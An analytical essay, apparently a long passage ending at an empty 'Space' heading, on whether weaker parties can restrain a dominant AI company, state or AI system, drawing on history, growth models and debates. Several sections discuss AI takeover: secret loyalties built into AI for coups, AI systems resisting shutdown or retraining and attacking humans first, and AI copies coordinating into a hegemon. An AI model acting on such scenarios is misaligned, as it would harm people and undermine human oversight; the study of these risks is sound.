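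The companies responded differently. OpenAI dismissed three employees on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though TechCrunch reported no link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with bringing in outside evaluators, moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, and delaying its next large training run. It is hard to know how much the resignations contributed, because both companies had also suffered serious security incidents and faced pressure from politicians.

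Employees' leverage will decline if AI takes over their research. A company that would be set back six months if 100 key people left today might be set back only a few weeks once AI could do most of their work. But the decline may not be steady. If AI speeds up everything except choosing which experiments to run, the few people who make that choice could hold up far more work by leaving than they can now. They would lose that leverage once AI could choose experiments well.

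A company with fewer researchers also has fewer people who could warn the public. Benton already worries that a company could lose control of its AI without anyone outside knowing.

### Citizens who could flee or refuse

Rulers have often responded to the threat of exit by outlawing it. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar considered a country with plenty of free land. If a family can grow 10 units of food on its own plot, a landlord has to let it keep at least 10, which leaves nothing for the landlord. A landlord who can stop the family from leaving might let it keep 6 and take 4. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no farm work cannot all exist together.

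Russia was his main example. Its conquests in the 1550s opened land to the south and east, and peasants began to leave the centre. The state's cavalrymen lived off estates that those peasants worked, so the government increasingly restricted the peasants' movement, and a law code of 1649 completed their serfdom. But scarce labour does not always lead to serfdom. After the Black Death killed perhaps half of England's people, landlords tried to hold down wages and restrict movement, yet serfdom declined. Workers gain from being needed only if their rulers are unable or unwilling to hold them by force.

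Difficult terrain sometimes helped people escape a state's control. The political scientist James Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that many people in the highlands of Southeast Asia descended from people who had fled taxes, conscription or slavery in the rice-growing kingdoms below. The kingdoms needed farmers and soldiers close to the court, but many of those who moved uphill grew scattered root crops that officials could not easily find or seize. The historian Victor Lieberman thought Scott exaggerated how much flight had shaped highland life. Scott thought the refuge had largely disappeared since 1945, as roads, aircraft and modern communications made it easier for states to control the hills. Cheap drones and automated surveillance would make hiding from the state even harder.

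People who cannot flee can still refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz took control of Berlin with several thousand troops. Workers began a general strike, many civil servants ignored the new government's orders, and the coup collapsed in four days.

### When rulers no longer need people's work

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future ruler with the government of a state that lives on oil. Such governments often neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. AI that replaces workers could give any government or company a similar source of income. For example, a ruler who cares only about revenue will fund schools if spending 10 on them eventually raises tax revenue by 15, but not if AI does most of the work and the same spending raises revenue by only 2. A general strike would also lose much of its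 force, since the AI would keep working.

Norway is the obvious counterexample. It was already a democracy with strong institutions when companies found large oil deposits there in 1969, which may be why oil money did not make it less democratic. It has since saved much of the income in a public fund. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals had not generally made countries more authoritarian over the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did begin to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the revenue from foreign companies.

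But Norway still needs its workers. Most work outside the oil industry, and the state taxes their wages. Pensioners are a closer comparison, because democracies support them long after most have stopped working. They can vote, and the law protects their pensions and savings. Citizens who owned shares in AI companies could likewise have an income without a job. These protections could last a long time if voters used them to claim part of the wealth AI produced.

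*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how these checks might weaken without anyone seizing power. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need them as workers, consumers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, organisations that rely on it may outcompete those that keep humans in charge. They could then spend their profits on lobbying, and on media that shape what voters want, to obtain laws that favour further automation. Elections would continue, but voters would have less influence over government. Norway's oil companies can also lobby, but AI could itself write laws, run ministries and persuade voters, which oil cannot do.

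A faster danger is that someone ignores the law altogether. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that people who seize power have always needed others to help them. A leader with sufficiently capable AI could replace officials and soldiers with systems that obey only that leader. Kapp failed partly because civil servants would not work for him, and with such systems he would not have needed them. Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI that the government or army already uses, or a small group could keep the best systems for planning and hacking to itself.

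Votes and property rights depend more on who controls force than on who does the work. A country that automated its factories but kept human soldiers and police would still have people who could refuse an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse illegal orders too. This training would protect citizens only as long as nobody could secretly retrain the AI.

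## Whether weaker parties can combine before a leader pulls away

The strike that defeated Wolfgang Kapp worked because so many people refused to cooperate at once. A civil servant who stayed home alone would probably just have lost their job. Similarly, few countries can hurt a dominant actor much by leaving or resisting alone, so exit and defensive investment often depend on enough countries acting together before the leader is too far ahead.

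Political scientists use "balancing" to describe states arming or forming alliances to offset a stronger power. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) distinguishes external balancing, or making alliances, from internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, often by copying the leader's technology. A national AI programme is internal balancing, and the joint frontier project that Leicht proposes would be both. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth test the theory that no state can come to dominate a group of independent states, because the others combine against any state that threatens to.

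The main reason to doubt that weaker parties can combine in time is the free-rider problem. Every state benefits from a coalition that restrains the leader, including those that never joined. Suppose five countries would each lose 60 if the leader came to dominate them. Each country that joins a coalition gives up 10 and raises the chance of stopping the leader by 10 percentage points. That increase is worth only 6 to that country, so none of them joins. If all five joined, however, each would give up 10 and gain 30.

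The problem is milder when a coalition needs a minimum number of members. If any four of the five countries could certainly stop the leader and three have already joined, the fourth gains 60 by contributing 10. But the leader can offer one or two countries a better deal for staying out, and a country that doubts the others will join may accept very little. The ancient Chinese state of Qin, which had conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC, was good at making such deals. Victoria Hui, who wrote the book's chapter on China, stresses that expanding states also bribed officials in rival states and played factions there off against each other.

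States may also disagree about whom to balance against. Those nearest a threat have the most reason to resist it, and distant states are tempted to leave the work to them. A coalition against one strong state can also help another, which is a problem for a European government that worries about both the United States and China.

### How often states have balanced

Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from modern Europe, where no ruler managed to conquer all the others. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looks for evidence elsewhere. The companion book by Kaufman and colleagues contains eight case studies, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The contributors examined whether one state came to dominate and whether the others tried to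 prevent it, and they found that domination was the usual outcome.

The editors then turned to a database covering most of recorded international history. According to Oxford University Press (2019), the book surveys more than forty systems of states over 7,500 years and finds that balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. This count shows how unequal states were but not whether anyone tried to prevent domination, so it does not imply that a coalition today would have an even chance.

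The reasons domination succeeded may be more useful than the count. Empires grew when rulers found better ways to govern distant places and communicate with them, and AI may be another advance of this kind. Rivals could have copied a leader's reforms, but powerful groups at home often blocked changes that would have reduced their wealth or status. When one European state became too strong, powers from the edge of the system, such as Russia and later the United States, joined its opponents. A system that already covers the whole world has no such powers left to join.

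Even in Europe, states balanced only against some leaders. Jack Levy and William Thompson studied great-power alliances from 1495 onward. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) restates an earlier finding that great powers systematically combined against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker land powers that were in the lead, or against sea powers, such as Britain, that came equally close to dominating the wider world. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) reports that as sea power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became rarer and smaller, and more states allied with it.

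They attribute the difference to what the leaders wanted. A land power with a large army could take its neighbours' territory, while a sea power mostly wanted access to their markets. A country that grows rich by selling AI looks more like a sea power. Other governments may want its products and friendship more than they fear its lead, at least until it uses that lead against them. In June 2026, allies who had lost access to American models mostly asked for it back.

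Historians and political scientists also disagree about how well Europe balanced when the danger was obvious. Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, argue that states balanced against the Soviet Union but not against Napoleon, although he was at least as great a threat. This may be too strong, because several coalitions fought him, but they seldom included all the other major powers. Prussia stayed out of the war of 1805, in which France defeated Austria and Russia, and lost its own war with France the following year. Russia then became France's ally. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria did not all fight on the same side until 1813, after Napoleon had lost most of his army in Russia.

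Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a blog post about a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory don't fit the evidence, though a weaker version might. States often try to offset a dangerous rival, but their efforts can be too late or too small to stop it.

### What a superpower does when nobody can balance it

No coalition formed against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. Monteiro's 2011 article *Unrest Assured* examines what this meant for weaker states. It classes the other nuclear states as major powers, which could deter even the United States, and the rest as minor powers, which could not. Japan, despite its wealth, counted as a minor power.

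During the Cold War, a minor power that quarrelled with one superpower could look to the other for help. An attack on it might lead to a confrontation between the superpowers, which gave both a reason for caution. With only one superpower left, a threatened minor power has no comparable sponsor. Monteiro expected the superpower to fight such states fairly often, even if it wanted only to preserve existing borders and alliances. These states cannot be sure that its aims will stay limited, so some of them arm, and the superpower may fight to stop them.

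He compared how much time great powers had spent at war in three periods, counting each year of each great power separately.

| Period | Great powers | Years counted | Years at war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 791 | 143 | 18% |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 88 | 14 | 16% |
| 1990–2011 | One | 22 | 13 | 59% |

*Source: Monteiro.*

The last row covers one country over 22 years. Eleven of its 13 years at war came from Afghanistan and Iraq, two wars that began within two years of the attacks of September 2001. The figure might have been much lower under a different American president or without the attacks. Monteiro wrote that the period was too short to test his theory. In *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, Terhalle (2011) disputed the theory, arguing that a world with one superpower is more peaceful than theorists predict.

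Still, the four wars in the table were against Iraq (twice), Serbia and Afghanistan, none of which had nuclear weapons or a great power willing to fight for it. The United States fought none of the states that Monteiro classed as major powers. If only states with nuclear weapons can restrain an AI leader, other states may have good reason to expect more demands, and more force, once no coalition can help them.

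### How long a coalition has

A coalition that would be strong enough today may be too weak by the time it forms. Suppose the leader produces 25 percent of the world's output, roughly the current American share, and everyone else's output grows by 10 percent a year.

| Leader's growth per year | Share after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 34% | 44% | 12.6 years |
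| 30% | 35% | 43% | 64% | 6.6 years |
| 100% | 67% | 87% | 99% | 1.8 years |

*Illustration with invented growth rates.*

If governments take three years to agree on a coalition, the leader will by then have less than a third of world output in the first row of the table and two-thirds in the last. If they take another two years, their combined share will be only 13 percent at 100 percent growth.

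These shares measure output, which is an imperfect guide to power. A coalition with 13 percent of world output might still have nuclear weapons, or make a part that the leader cannot do without. The table also assumes that nobody else ever learns to grow as fast. If the rest of the world also began doubling its output every year, the leader's share would stop rising. It would settle at 38 percent if the others were one year behind, 52 percent if they were two years behind and 87 percent if they were five. The leader's final share therefore depends heavily on how fast its technology spreads.

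### Outgrowing the world without attacking it

In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether the leading AI country could come to produce nearly everything without using force or breaking any international norm. He starts from the possibility that AI and robots could do all the work. An economy could then use its output to build more of them, which would raise output further, so a larger economy might grow faster than a smaller one. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

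To illustrate the idea, he uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is proportional to the economy's size. Take two separate economies that start at 60 and 40. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger has 86 percent of the total. Once the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 percent. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a period before growth runs into physical limits.

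Trade makes it harder for a leader to pull away. Countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, so the other countries could form a bloc with 75 percent of world output and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can safely pull away from the rest. Davidson thinks a single country might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

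The allies' choice may therefore decide the outcome. If they don't join the United States, it would first have to double its share, and they could make that harder by trading more with each other and with everyone else. The United States could leave its rivals behind with the allies' help, but it might not need them afterwards. In Davidson's version of this worry, 51 people out of 100 combine and outgrow the other 49, and 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to combine in the first place. He doubts that this fear would stop a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy, or one whose members could make binding promises to each other.

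No country can make everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could produce advanced chips alone. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, but a country that had more than half of world output still has more than half afterwards. Such a country could also separate gradually and accept slower growth for a while. If its economy were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss, and threatening to separate might be enough to get it favourable terms of trade.

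Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Buyers can take a robot apart, or train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use. American companies would also compete to sell AI to foreign factories, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. The resulting robots might be built in Germany, where the government could tax them.

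To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power and wanted to dominate the world, or if the United States and its allies were trying to hold back authoritarian countries. Otherwise he expects much of the technology to spread. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

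A company might find that coordination easier, since it decides what to sell. Davidson imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on frontier AI and acquires $1 trillion worth of machinery. If the machinery doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion worth owned by the rest of the world. If it doubled once a year, it would be worth only about $1.7 trillion by then. He originally thought such rapid doubling unlikely just after AI matched human abilities, but later found it more plausible if a further burst of software progress came first. He notes that the company's government would have strong reasons to intervene.

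Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that copying would be too slow to help. People take months or years to buy a new product, take it apart, work out how it was made and build their own. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, human engineers elsewhere would not copy 100 times faster. A six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and whatever the followers copied would already be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because few humans would know anything worth stealing.

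Davidson answered that the engineers in other countries would also have AI, either from China or bought from American companies. Kokotajlo thought that AI six months behind the leader's would still be much too slow. Davidson accepted that this could happen while software improved very rapidly. But if factories and robots then took many years to multiply, the followers' AI could catch up before most of the growth happened.

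They also disagreed about how much a company such as ASML could demand. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse the leader's offer, wait six months and work with the next-best AI developer instead. Kokotajlo expected a leader with superintelligence to get around a refusal by stealing ASML's data, buying the company or paying its suppliers more. ASML's outside option therefore gives it much leverage only if the leader cannot replace it within those six months.

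### When a lead compounds and when it erodes

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), examines which of these outcomes to expect by modeling a leading and a following bloc and tracking the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps growing by itself and that the follower can no longer close in any useful length of time.

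In the simplest case, both blocs have enough hardware. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both measured in logarithms. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, they change at the rates

x: ax + bz

z: rx + cz.

The number a is negative if followers copy the leader's technology. At −0.14, for example, copying alone would halve the quality gap in about five years. Similarly, c is negative if followers catch up in using AI. The number b measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and r how much better AI leads to wider use. The lead erodes if

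a + c < 0 and ac > br.

Suppose a and c are both −0.2, so ac is 0.04. If b and r are both 0.1, br is 0.01 and the lead disappears. If they are both 0.3, br is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though followers copy just as quickly as before. If better AI speeds up its own improvement enough to raise a above zero, the lead grows whatever the other values are.

A shortage of chips or electricity limits how widely the leader can use its AI, which gives the follower time. But the leader can spend its higher income on more data centres, learn from using them, and earn still more. If it adds hardware fast enough, the shortage protects its lead, because the follower cannot afford to keep pace.

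Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The lead eroded in about a fifth of them, while in about half, the leader's income grew to more than 100 times the follower's within 20 years. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs that reached this hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent. The share in which the lead eroded hardly changed.

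These shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose, so they are not forecasts. He drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60 percent of the runs assumed that AI progress feeds on itself. Those runs accounted for 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. He drew b and r from between 0 and 1 because there is no evidence about their real values. The conditions for a lead to grow or erode are more useful than the percentages, since researchers could try to measure how quickly followers copy and how much companies learn from deploying their models.

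He also tested two policies the follower could adopt after the leader's income had reached five times its own. One restricts the leader's access to chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. The other keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

| Policy, at medium strength | Hundredfold gap avoided if AI progress feeds on itself | If it does not |
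|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips and hardware | 6% | 68% |
| Restrict access to markets | 1% | 15% |

*Share of the runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap within 20 years. Source: Sytsma, rounded.*

Stronger restrictions on hardware raised the figures in the first row to 12 and 93 percent. Acting earlier helped most in runs where AI progress sped up further progress. There, strong restrictions prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower imposed them early enough, and far fewer if it waited.

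The simulations assume that the follower can impose these policies, but imposing them may be the hardest part. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would have trouble cutting off the leader's chip supply unless it controlled a chokepoint. The model also has no alliances, so it cannot show whether several countries would agree to act. Its results suggest that they should not wait for proof that a lead is permanent, because by then most of their options would no longer work.

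### Escape velocity

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a LessWrong post, asks whether there will be an AI hegemon. It defines escape velocity as the point at which an actor's power sustains itself. An actor becomes a hegemon if it reaches that point before threatened parties can notice the danger, coordinate and act.

Suppose rivals take a year to notice that a leader is pulling away, a year to coordinate and a year to act, and that they can no longer check the leader once it has half of world output. In the earlier growth example, a leader whose economy doubled every year would reach that threshold more than a year before the coalition acted. One that grew by 30 percent a year would still be more than three years from the threshold when the coalition acted. Half of world output is only a convenient threshold, however, and nobody knows where the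 real one is or whether rivals would recognise it in time.

The post's historical examples are Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan. Each expanded faster than its opponents could combine and lost after its expansion slowed. The United States and the Soviet Union fought together against Germany despite their deeply opposed ideologies. But all three examples are conquerors who failed. Qin and Rome defeated their many opponents even though those opponents also had time to combine. These conquerors also made the danger obvious by invading their neighbours, whereas an economy that simply outgrew the others might give them no obvious moment to respond.

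The post also describes signs of balancing against Anthropic in 2026. Meta started a price war, the largest AI companies formed a coalition to support open-weight models, and the US government asserted its authority over the company. Each has another explanation, since companies cut prices to win customers and governments regulate technology they consider dangerous. The post proposes watching revenue growth as a sign that a company is approaching escape velocity. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 144 percent in the second, according to a securities filing. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

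One reader commented that if the transition is fast, the hegemon is more likely to be the developer than the developer's home government. That government might then belong in the coalition. It can do things foreign rivals cannot, such as seize a data centre or order a model offline, as it showed in June 2026. It would help much less if it had come to depend on the developer's AI for its own work.

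Another comment on the post suggests that any coalition could struggle to match the coordination of a single developer's AI systems. Organisations have usually become harder to manage as they grew, because people have different aims and keep things from each other. Copies of one AI may coordinate much better than people do, or than AI systems from different companies. If so, one developer's systems could grow into a very large organisation without the usual loss of efficiency, while an opposing coalition would still have to reconcile many governments and companies. A reply adds that this would hold whether the copies simply obeyed instructions or trusted each other because they shared values. Better alignment, meaning more success in making AI do what its developers intend, could therefore make a hegemon more likely.

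This advantage is plausible but unproven. Copies given different tasks and information could still work against each other, and a flaw in one would probably be in all of them. AI could also help a coalition by speeding up negotiations and checking that members keep their promises, but the members would need capable systems that the leader could not read or switch off.

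## What restrains an actor that no longer needs the weaker parties

If no coalition forms in time, each weaker party must deal alone with a leader that can make nearly everything for itself. In the earlier bargaining examples, the two sides could produce 100 together and the weaker one could get 30 elsewhere. Suppose the total has since grown to 1,000 and the outside option is still 30. An outside option protects an absolute amount whatever happens to the total, so the weaker party can still refuse any offer below 30 and is no poorer than before. But its guaranteed share has fallen from 30 percent to 3 percent.

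The weaker party could once hope for more than this minimum, because the dominant party got nothing without a deal. If the dominant party can now produce 960 alone, a deal adds only 10 to what the two sides could produce separately. An equal split of that gain leaves the weaker party with 35, and the most it could get by bargaining is 40.

A falling share of total income harms the weaker side when both sides want the same scarce things. A country whose income stays at 30 will get less land and energy for its money if a much richer buyer bids up prices. The share matters less in war. An attacker would gain at most 30, so a modest defence can make attacking unprofitable, unless better AI has made attacks much cheaper.

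### Trading or taking

The guarantee of 30 assumes that the stronger side leaves alone anyone who refuses its offer. *Comparative advantage and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that trade theory makes the same assumption. The theory shows that two parties do at least as well by trading as by ignoring each other, but it does not rule out one of them doing better still by killing the other and taking its property.

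Suppose the stronger side would win a war 95 percent of the time, and the fighting would destroy 10 of the weaker party's 30 units of wealth. The weaker party can then expect only 1 from a war, and the stronger side can expect 19 minus its own costs. If those costs are 4, the threat of war is credible, and the stronger side can demand up to 29 without fighting. If they are 25, the stronger side would lose 6 by attacking, so the cost of war deters it and the weaker party keeps its 30.

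*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) applies this reasoning to land disputes between white settlers and Native Americans. According to The American Conservative's summary of the model, better weapons on one side made fighting easier and so more likely, while clear and recognised land rights made bargaining more likely. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that settlers before the 1840s generally had to do any fighting over land themselves or with a local militia, which made them more willing to negotiate. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades, after the Mexican War had given the United States a standing army, battles outnumbered treaties. The army may not be the only cause, since far more settlers were also moving west.

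Counting treaties as peaceful trade also exaggerates how much trade protected the people who signed them. In *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on the terms of these treaties, Wood (1992) concluded that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for land.

### When a worker's land is worth more than the work

Many economists would still expect a very capable AI to find something worth buying from people. Suppose an AI is better than a person at maintaining its servers, but could earn 100 from research with the computing time that maintenance takes. A person could do the same maintenance in a day, which they would otherwise spend growing food worth 10. If the AI pays the person 40 to do it, the AI gains 60 and the person gains 30. Economists call this comparative advantage, where each side does the work for which it gives up less than the other would.

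The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs on this basis however good AI becomes. As AI gets more productive, its computing time becomes more valuable, so there is more reason to reserve it for the most valuable work and leave other work to people. The argument holds only if AI faces some limit that people do not share. A shortage of chips would meet this condition, but a shortage of energy or land would not, because people need those too.

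In the server example, the person needs some land and energy to live on. If the AI could earn 20 a day by using that land and energy itself, it gains more by leaving the person alone and continuing to trade, which earns it 60. If it could earn 300, taking the land and energy would more than make up for the lost trade, so trade no longer gives it a reason to spare the person. Even if the AI never uses force, it could outbid the person, because a tenant who earns 40 a day cannot pay a rent of 300.

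Someone who owns the land is in a much better position, because they can collect the 300 or refuse to sell. But that protection comes from property law and whoever enforces it. Horses had no such protection. Their population has fallen by 40 percent worldwide and 90 percent in Europe since 1890, according to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post stresses that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns.

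*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) argues that if human wages fall below subsistence, they might not recover. In an economy with only human workers, wages that low eventually reduce the number of workers, which pushes wages back up. AI workers may need less energy than people for the same output, so they could keep multiplying at wages on which people would starve. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. People could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, but they would depend on someone continuing to pay them.

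Smith thinks chips may stay scarcer than energy, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. He also expects most governments to stop AI from taking the energy people need. That is plausible while AI companies have to obey governments, but much less plausible if the dominant actor is stronger than any government or controls one.

### Why people do not trade with ants

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks it is misleading to compare trade between a far stronger AI and humans to trade between humans and ants. People who doubt that such an AI would trade with humans often make this comparison, since humans do not trade with ants, but Grace argues that ants have plenty to offer. They could clean the insides of pipes, drive pests from crops or look for leaks behind walls. She estimates that a million ants need about $3 worth of sugar a day, and that for about $5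 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. People charge about $35 an hour for light cleaning.

Nobody can force ants to do this work. People do not buy it from them either, because they cannot tell ants what they want or promise to pay them. An AI could tell people what it wants and promise to pay them.

Grace concedes that the argument is weak in one respect, because ants can do things humans cannot, while AI may eventually do everything humans can. People might then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. Explaining a task to a person could also take more effort than the task is worth. Daniel Filan, the interviewer in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), imagined server racks so finely tuned that teaching a person which parts to touch with which broom would be more work than sweeping them.

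Grace adds that a creature with no skills can still offer to get out of the way. Homeowners would put a plate of honey in the garden if the ants agreed to leave the house. But they would not spend more on honey than an exterminator charges, so this kind of trade protects the weak only if they are hard to remove.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

If trade restrains only a party that can rely on being paid, the law could help by making deals between humans and AI enforceable. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They have in mind systems about as capable as people, with goals that partly conflict with human ones. Under present law, the company that owns such a system can switch it off or retrain it, so the system has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act before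 it does. Salib and Goldstein give the two sides these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

*Source: Salib and Goldstein.*

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A contract not to attack would not solve this, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as a vaccine in return for some computing time. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 of them are worth more than the 5,000 either could get by attacking, so both have a reason to keep trading.

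The calculation treats future deals as worth as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more deals, but if the discount is large enough, no number of deals is enough. If each side values the next deal at d times the present one, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, each side could value next year up to about 20 percent less than this year and still prefer peace, but with one a month, the limit is only about 0.7 percent. Larger deals would make peace more attractive, though very large ones would be harder to enforce.

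Each side also has to trust the other. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each, a side should still attack first when it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to keep the peace. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17 percent.

Filan raised probably the most serious objection. AI is likely to improve faster than people do, so both sides may foresee a time when the AI no longer benefits from trade. That expectation would give people a reason to attack while they still could, and the AI a reason to attack first. Salib accepted that if trade were predictably going to end soon, this would probably cause conflict now. He replied that it is hard to tell when trade would stop being worthwhile, and that people could use the time before then to shape what comes next, for instance by making an AI's rights depend on its accepting limits that slow AI progress.

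Salib and Goldstein would also forbid AI systems with rights to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They concede that without these limits, rights could help a moderately powerful AI become one that people could not defeat. They think conflict with a moderately powerful AI is nearly certain if it has no rights, so granting rights would at worst postpone the conflict. But the delay could leave people worse off, because they might have won the earlier fight.

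In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) also wants a contract between humans and AI, partly because people cannot indefinitely keep an advantage over systems that surpass them in speed and intelligence. If that is right, people will also eventually be unable to punish a breach of the contract. Salib and Goldstein mention one possible remedy, a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over. This could restrain an AI that no longer needed human work, provided the AI could not disable the system first.

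### Conquest and survival

Past conquerors were seldom as self-sufficient as a leader with superintelligence might be. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The following summer, the Aztecs drove the Spanish out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, killing hundreds. When Cortés besieged the city in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox brought by the Europeans had also killed many of the defenders.

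The Spanish crown rewarded Tlaxcala with self-government and other privileges, but Tlaxcala still became a Spanish subject. It had the most bargaining power while the Aztecs were undefeated, but it helped defeat them, which removed the only local rival that might have balanced the Spanish. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro led 168 men in capturing the Inca emperor in 1532, just after a civil war, and peoples whom the Incas had conquered then helped the Spanish. Part of the Inca leadership held out in the forested mountains of Vilcabamba until 1572.

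Ethiopia had more time to prepare and could buy modern weapons. Italy claimed it as a protectorate under an 1889 treaty whose Italian and Amharic versions differed. Emperor Menelik II rejected the claim. He had spent years buying rifles from European traders, including Italians. On 1 March 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, defeated an army of about 17,000 Italians and Eritreans at Adwa. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

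Weaker parties cannot rely on numbers alone to restrain a stronger one. At Omdurman in 1898, a Sudanese army of about 50,000 with few modern rifles attacked a British and Egyptian force half its size. Around 10,000 Sudanese died, compared with fewer than 50 on the other side.

Ethiopia's safety lasted until 1935, when Italy invaded again with aircraft and poison gas. Italy occupied the capital the following year. In the months before the invasion, Britain and France refused to sell arms to either side, which hurt Ethiopia much more because Italy made its own.

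American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, and Western powers then imposed treaties that restricted its tariffs and exempted their citizens from its courts. The Meiji government, which took power in 1868, introduced conscription, hired foreign experts and bought warships from British yards while Japanese shipbuilders learned the trade. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Foreigners' exemption from Japanese courts ended in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. It had also become a danger to weaker neighbours, taking Taiwan in 1895 and annexing Korea in 1910.

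Both survivors, Japan and Ethiopia, had time, suppliers willing to sell them modern weapons, and strong powers that distrusted each other. Japan had about 40 years between the arrival of the American ships and its war with China. Britain sold it a fleet and in 1902 became its ally, because both countries worried about Russia. Ethiopia could buy rifles in the 1890s partly because France did not want Italy to control the region.

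An AI leader might leave its rivals much less time. Situational Awareness, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Weaker parties might also have no suppliers if every developer of the best models refused to sell. Open-weight models are the closest current equivalent to the rifles Menelik bought, but they are some months behind the frontier.

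The Gulf War shows how easily a side with a large lead can destroy an opposing army, but it is weaker evidence about ruling a country. The coalition stopped after expelling Iraq from Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power until the United States invaded in 2003. Thousands of American soldiers died during the occupation. An AI leader with robot soldiers and police could avoid most of those losses, and if it wanted only the land, it would not need the inhabitants' cooperation.

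### Space

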